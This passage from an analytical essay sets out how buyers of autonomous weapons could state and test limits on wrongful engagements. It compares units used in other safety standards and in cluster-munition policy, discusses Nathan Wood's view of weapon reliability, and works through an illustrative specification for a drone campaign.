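| Flies where there are ten times as many targets | Engagement | 10 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| Keeps each drone over empty desert for another 12 hours | Hour of loitering | 1 in 40 | 1 in 160 |
| Splits each sortie into four of one hour | Sortie | 1 in 10 | 1 in 40 |

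Counting boulders is the easiest trick because it changes only the accounting. A buyer can prevent it by asking for a separate rate for each type of object. To prevent the other three, the buyer needs one more number for each: non-targets met per target, non-targets met per hour, and hours searched per sortie. A developer who has to publish those figures gains nothing from the changes in the table.

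Some of the changes are good tactics. Sending drones where targets are plentiful produces fewer wrongful attacks for each correct one, and hourly sorties give a commander three extra chances to call a halt. But it is deceptive to quote the resulting rate for a place or mission where those conditions don't hold.

Long waits can make an hourly rate almost meaningless. Work describes CAPTOR, an American Cold War mine designed to be moored in deep water, listen for Soviet submarines and release a torpedo at one. He judged the risk of unintended engagements extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines would know where the mines were. Suppose 100 such mines lay armed for six months, twenty submarines passed, and the mines attacked a friendly one. The error rate would be one in 438,000 mine-hours, but one in twenty encounters.

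A limit on a campaign's total needs to specify the campaign's dates and area. Otherwise, a force allowed ten wrongful engagements per campaign could have forty a year by calling each season a separate campaign. Whatever the unit, a force that doesn't look for its mistakes will also appear to make fewer than it does, as the ground survey in Iraq showed.

A figure can mislead by measuring something other than failures. Opinio Juris reports a Pentagon claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the claim, and a faster check may be no more accurate.

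### Limits in other fields

Engineers in other fields have chosen different units for reasons that partly carry over to weapons.

| Rule | Unit | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 3 of 4, for a safety system needed at most once a year | Demand | 1 dangerous failure in 1,000 |
| IEC 61508, same level, for a system needed more often | Hour | 1 dangerous failure in 10 million |
| US and European guidance on airliner systems | Flight hour | About 1 in a billion for each catastrophic type of failure |
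| US rules on commercial launches | Launch | 1 in 10,000 expected casualties among the public |
| MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard | Life of one item, and of the fleet | Officials accept or reject the risk according to its level |
| US cluster munition policy of 2008 | Submunition | 1 per cent unexploded after arming |

In IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, the unit depends on how often a system is used. An emergency shutdown valve may go years without being needed, so engineers state its chance of failing when called on. For a system in frequent or continuous use, they state the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The two scales roughly agree at one demand a year. At that rate, a valve that fails on one demand in 1,000 fails about once in 1,000 years, which is close to once in 10 million hours.

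By that reasoning, an autonomous weapon should have an hourly failure limit because it makes decisions continuously. But the standard assumes that installers know roughly how often a system will have to act. A weapon that encounters 12 non-targets an hour over a desert and 48,000 over a town has no typical hour, so the reasoning fits a gun that defends one ship on one route better than a munition that could search anywhere.

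The airliner figure is useful mainly for how it was derived, by starting from a total and working back. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them due to failures of the aircraft's systems. The resulting allowance of one such accident in 10 million hours was divided equally among an assumed 100 types of catastrophic failure. Engineers usually calculate the hourly figure by dividing the chance of failure on a typical flight by the length of the flight. A fault that can occur only on landing therefore looks five times rarer on a ten-hour flight than on a two-hour one, just as time spent loitering over empty ground can make a weapon's hourly failure rate look lower.

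The American launch rules come closest to counting harm. An operator must calculate the expected number of casualties, which depends on the rocket's chance of failure and on how many people live beneath its path. The operator can reduce this figure by moving the path out to sea or by building a more reliable rocket. The rules cap the figure for each launch. They also limit the risk to any one member of the public to one in a million per launch, so that an operator can't meet the collective limit by concentrating the danger on a few people. They set no limit on the yearly total. A thousand launches at the collective limit would have an expected total of 0.1 casualties.

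MIL-STD-882E has analysts describe a hazard's probability both for one item and for the whole fleet. A "remote" mishap is unlikely but possible in the life of one item, and can reasonably be expected somewhere in the fleet. If each of 20,000 munitions had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrongful engagement in its lifetime, the army should expect two wrongful engagements, though a soldier who handled one munition would probably never see any. The standard lets analysts choose the unit of exposure, such as missile firings, flight hours or miles driven, as long as they state it.

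The industrial and airliner limits apply to hardware that fails at random. Both regimes regulate software by prescribing how carefully engineers must design and check it. MIL-STD-882E states that the probability of a single software function failing is difficult to determine. It grades software by how much control it has, with "autonomous" as the highest category, and requires more rigorous work for higher grades. These precedents therefore offer units but no tested numerical limit for recognition errors. The error rate of recognition software is easier to measure than that of most control software, because testers can show the software many thousands of objects and count its mistakes.

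### Cluster munitions on the test range and in the field

A cluster munition scatters many small bombs, called submunitions, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians for years. In 2001 Defence Secretary William Cohen directed that new American submunitions should work at least 99 per cent of the time. In 2008 Defence Secretary Robert Gates ordered that from the end of 2018 US forces should use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. In 2017 the Pentagon dropped that deadline and let commanders keep using older stocks.

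Stating the limit per submunition made 1 per cent sound smaller than it was. The American M26 rocket carried 644 submunitions, and a launcher fired twelve rockets in a salvo, or 7,728 submunitions. At a 1 per cent failure rate, each salvo would have left about 77 unexploded submunitions. Gates's limit also counted only failures after arming, so it excluded submunitions that never armed, even though someone would still have to remove them.

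Cluster submunitions have failed more often in the field than in tests. Tests had put the failure rate of the M85, an Israeli submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, at around 1 or 2 per cent. A 2007 report by the charity Norwegian People's Aid, based on strike sites from the 2006 war in Lebanon, found that about 10 per cent had failed. The Congressional Research Service found a similar gap for cluster munitions generally: some manufacturers claimed failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent, while clearance specialists frequently reported 10 to 30 per cent. Soft ground, vegetation and slopes can stop a fuze from working, and test ranges are usually firm and flat.

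The comparison is not exact, because a fuze fails mechanically and recognition software fails by misclassifying what its sensors detect. But duds are easier to test for, since testers can drop thousands of submunitions and count what is left on the ground. Even so, the field rate was several times higher than they estimated. A buyer of autonomous weapons has no reason to expect a smaller gap between the estimated and actual failure rates.

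### Wood on weapons and their users

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood doubts that a weapon has a failure rate of its own. He begins with a rifle, for which the only failure of interest is jamming. The rifle may jam more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. The rate also depends on the user, because a trained marine keeps sand out of the breech and an untrained user may not. Wood then argues that a system must be predictable to be reliable, and that predictability varies with the observer, just as a dog's owner can predict behavior that a stranger cannot. He concludes that reliability is a property of a weapon as used by a particular person for a particular task.

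Wood's most instructive case is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. Wood says that if a crew fires it where both are present and it destroys a civilian one, the missile behaved predictably and the crew used it negligently. Comparisons should therefore be between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones, never between a machine in a laboratory and a person.

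Wood is right that a bare figure such as "99.9 per cent reliable" is useless, but his examples don't show that a figure with stated conditions is useless. An army could sensibly specify how often a rifle may jam per 1,000 rounds in sand when ordinary soldiers clean it. In the missile case, the attack on the civilian transmitter counts as a wrongful engagement whether the crew or the seeker was at fault.

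If results depend on the user, testers should watch ordinary crews choose areas, load target profiles and launch the weapon, rather than the developer's engineers, who would do all of that better. The Patriot batteries' errors support this, since they came from the crews' training as well as the software. The crew of an autonomous weapon can apply its skill mainly before launch. A marine can clear a jammed rifle between shots, but a crew that can't recall a munition can't intervene when the weapon is over a busy street.

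Wood's own example of acceptable use depends on limiting exposure. He thinks an army might send a fully autonomous weapon to clear an enemy trench without supervision, if it restricted the weapon to that purely military site for a short time. In another article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Wood argues that critics who call autonomous weapons unlawful because they cannot reliably tell targets from civilians misunderstand the legal principle of distinction. If he is right, a high wrongful share would not by itself make a weapon illegal, though it would still be a strong reason not to buy it.

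### A combined specification

A buyer can apply all three arguments in one specification by setting a limit per non-target that testers can check, an allowance of hours that the commander controls, and a total that follows from them. Such limits could go in the requirements document that US weapons programmes already used. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes how programmes recorded a weapon's safety attributes there, in words and numbers, before full development began, so that testers could later measure the weapon against them.

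Suppose an army wants a reusable drone to hunt tanks in a farming district for one month. Each drone searches 100 square kilometres an hour. The army allows its drones a combined 100 hours of searching in clear daylight and ten in fog, rain or darkness. All the numbers are invented.

| Non-target | Assumed number per km² | Highest permitted chance of attack, clear | Highest permitted chance, poor visibility | Expected wrongful engagements, 100 clear hours | Expected, 10 poor hours |
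|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and vans | 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Buses and lorries | 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tractors and diggers | 0.2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Armoured ambulances | 0.005 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Each expected number is the area searched multiplied by the density and the permitted chance. In clear weather the drones search 10,000 square kilometres and encounter 40,000 cars and vans. At one error in 100,000, they attack 0.4 of these on average. If the drones meet the limits and the densities are right, the campaign total averages at most 2.1 wrongful engagements. If errors are also independent, a campaign at that limit has a 12 per cent chance of no wrongful engagements and about a 2 per cent chance of more than five. The ten hours of poor visibility account for at most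 a tenth of the flying time but a third of the expected harm, so a commander who wanted a lower total would cut those hours first.

The assumed density holds only for this district. In a town with 200 non-targets per square kilometre, in the same proportions, the drones would use up the clear-weather allowance in about two and a half hours. The specification should therefore require a new calculation whenever the army changes the area, and a new count of vehicles if refugees or harvest traffic fill the roads.

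A limit on the total number of wrongful engagements does not guarantee that they will be an acceptable share of all engagements. If the district holds 110 tanks and the drones attack 80 per cent of them, 2.1 wrongful engagements are about 2 per cent of all engagements. If the enemy has withdrawn all but 11 tanks, the same 2.1 are about 19 per cent. The army could add a condition that permission lapses when reconnaissance finds fewer than, say, 50 tanks.

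By the rule of three, showing that a weapon meets the limit in every row would take about 450,000 error-free trials, all on different objects in varied conditions. The clear-weather rows alone would take 300,000 trials with cars and vans, 60,000 with buses and lorries, 15,000 with tractors and diggers, and 1,500 with armoured ambulances. Showing that the campaign total was below 2.1 would take about 82,000 error-free trials, if the trials included objects in the same proportions as the drones would meet them. But only about 80 of those trials would involve an armoured ambulance, so the test could easily fail to reveal that a weapon attacked one armoured ambulance in 100.

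The table can permit a chance of attack 200 times higher for an ambulance than for a car because there are so few ambulances that they add little to the total. This may be unfair to ambulance crews. A buyer who adopted the launch rules' separate limit for individuals would lower the permitted chance for ambulances first, or forbid attacks on anything that might be an ambulance and accept more missed tanks.

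The M85 example is a reason to start well below the allowance. If the drones erred ten times as often in the field as in tests, the expected total would be 21 wrongful engagements. The army could first release ten clear hours and one poor hour, send people to inspect every strike, and release the rest only if the record supported it. That first release would be a weak test, because even at ten times the permitted rate it would produce only 2.1 wrongful engagements on average, and none about 12 per cent of the time. It would still probably reveal a tenfold gap before the army had flown most of its hours.

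A flaw shared across the weapons could cause far more wrongful engagements than any average suggests, so the specification should also cap the number of weapons that are beyond recall at the same time. With five drones in the air carrying four missiles each, up to twenty wrongful engagements could occur before anyone intervened.
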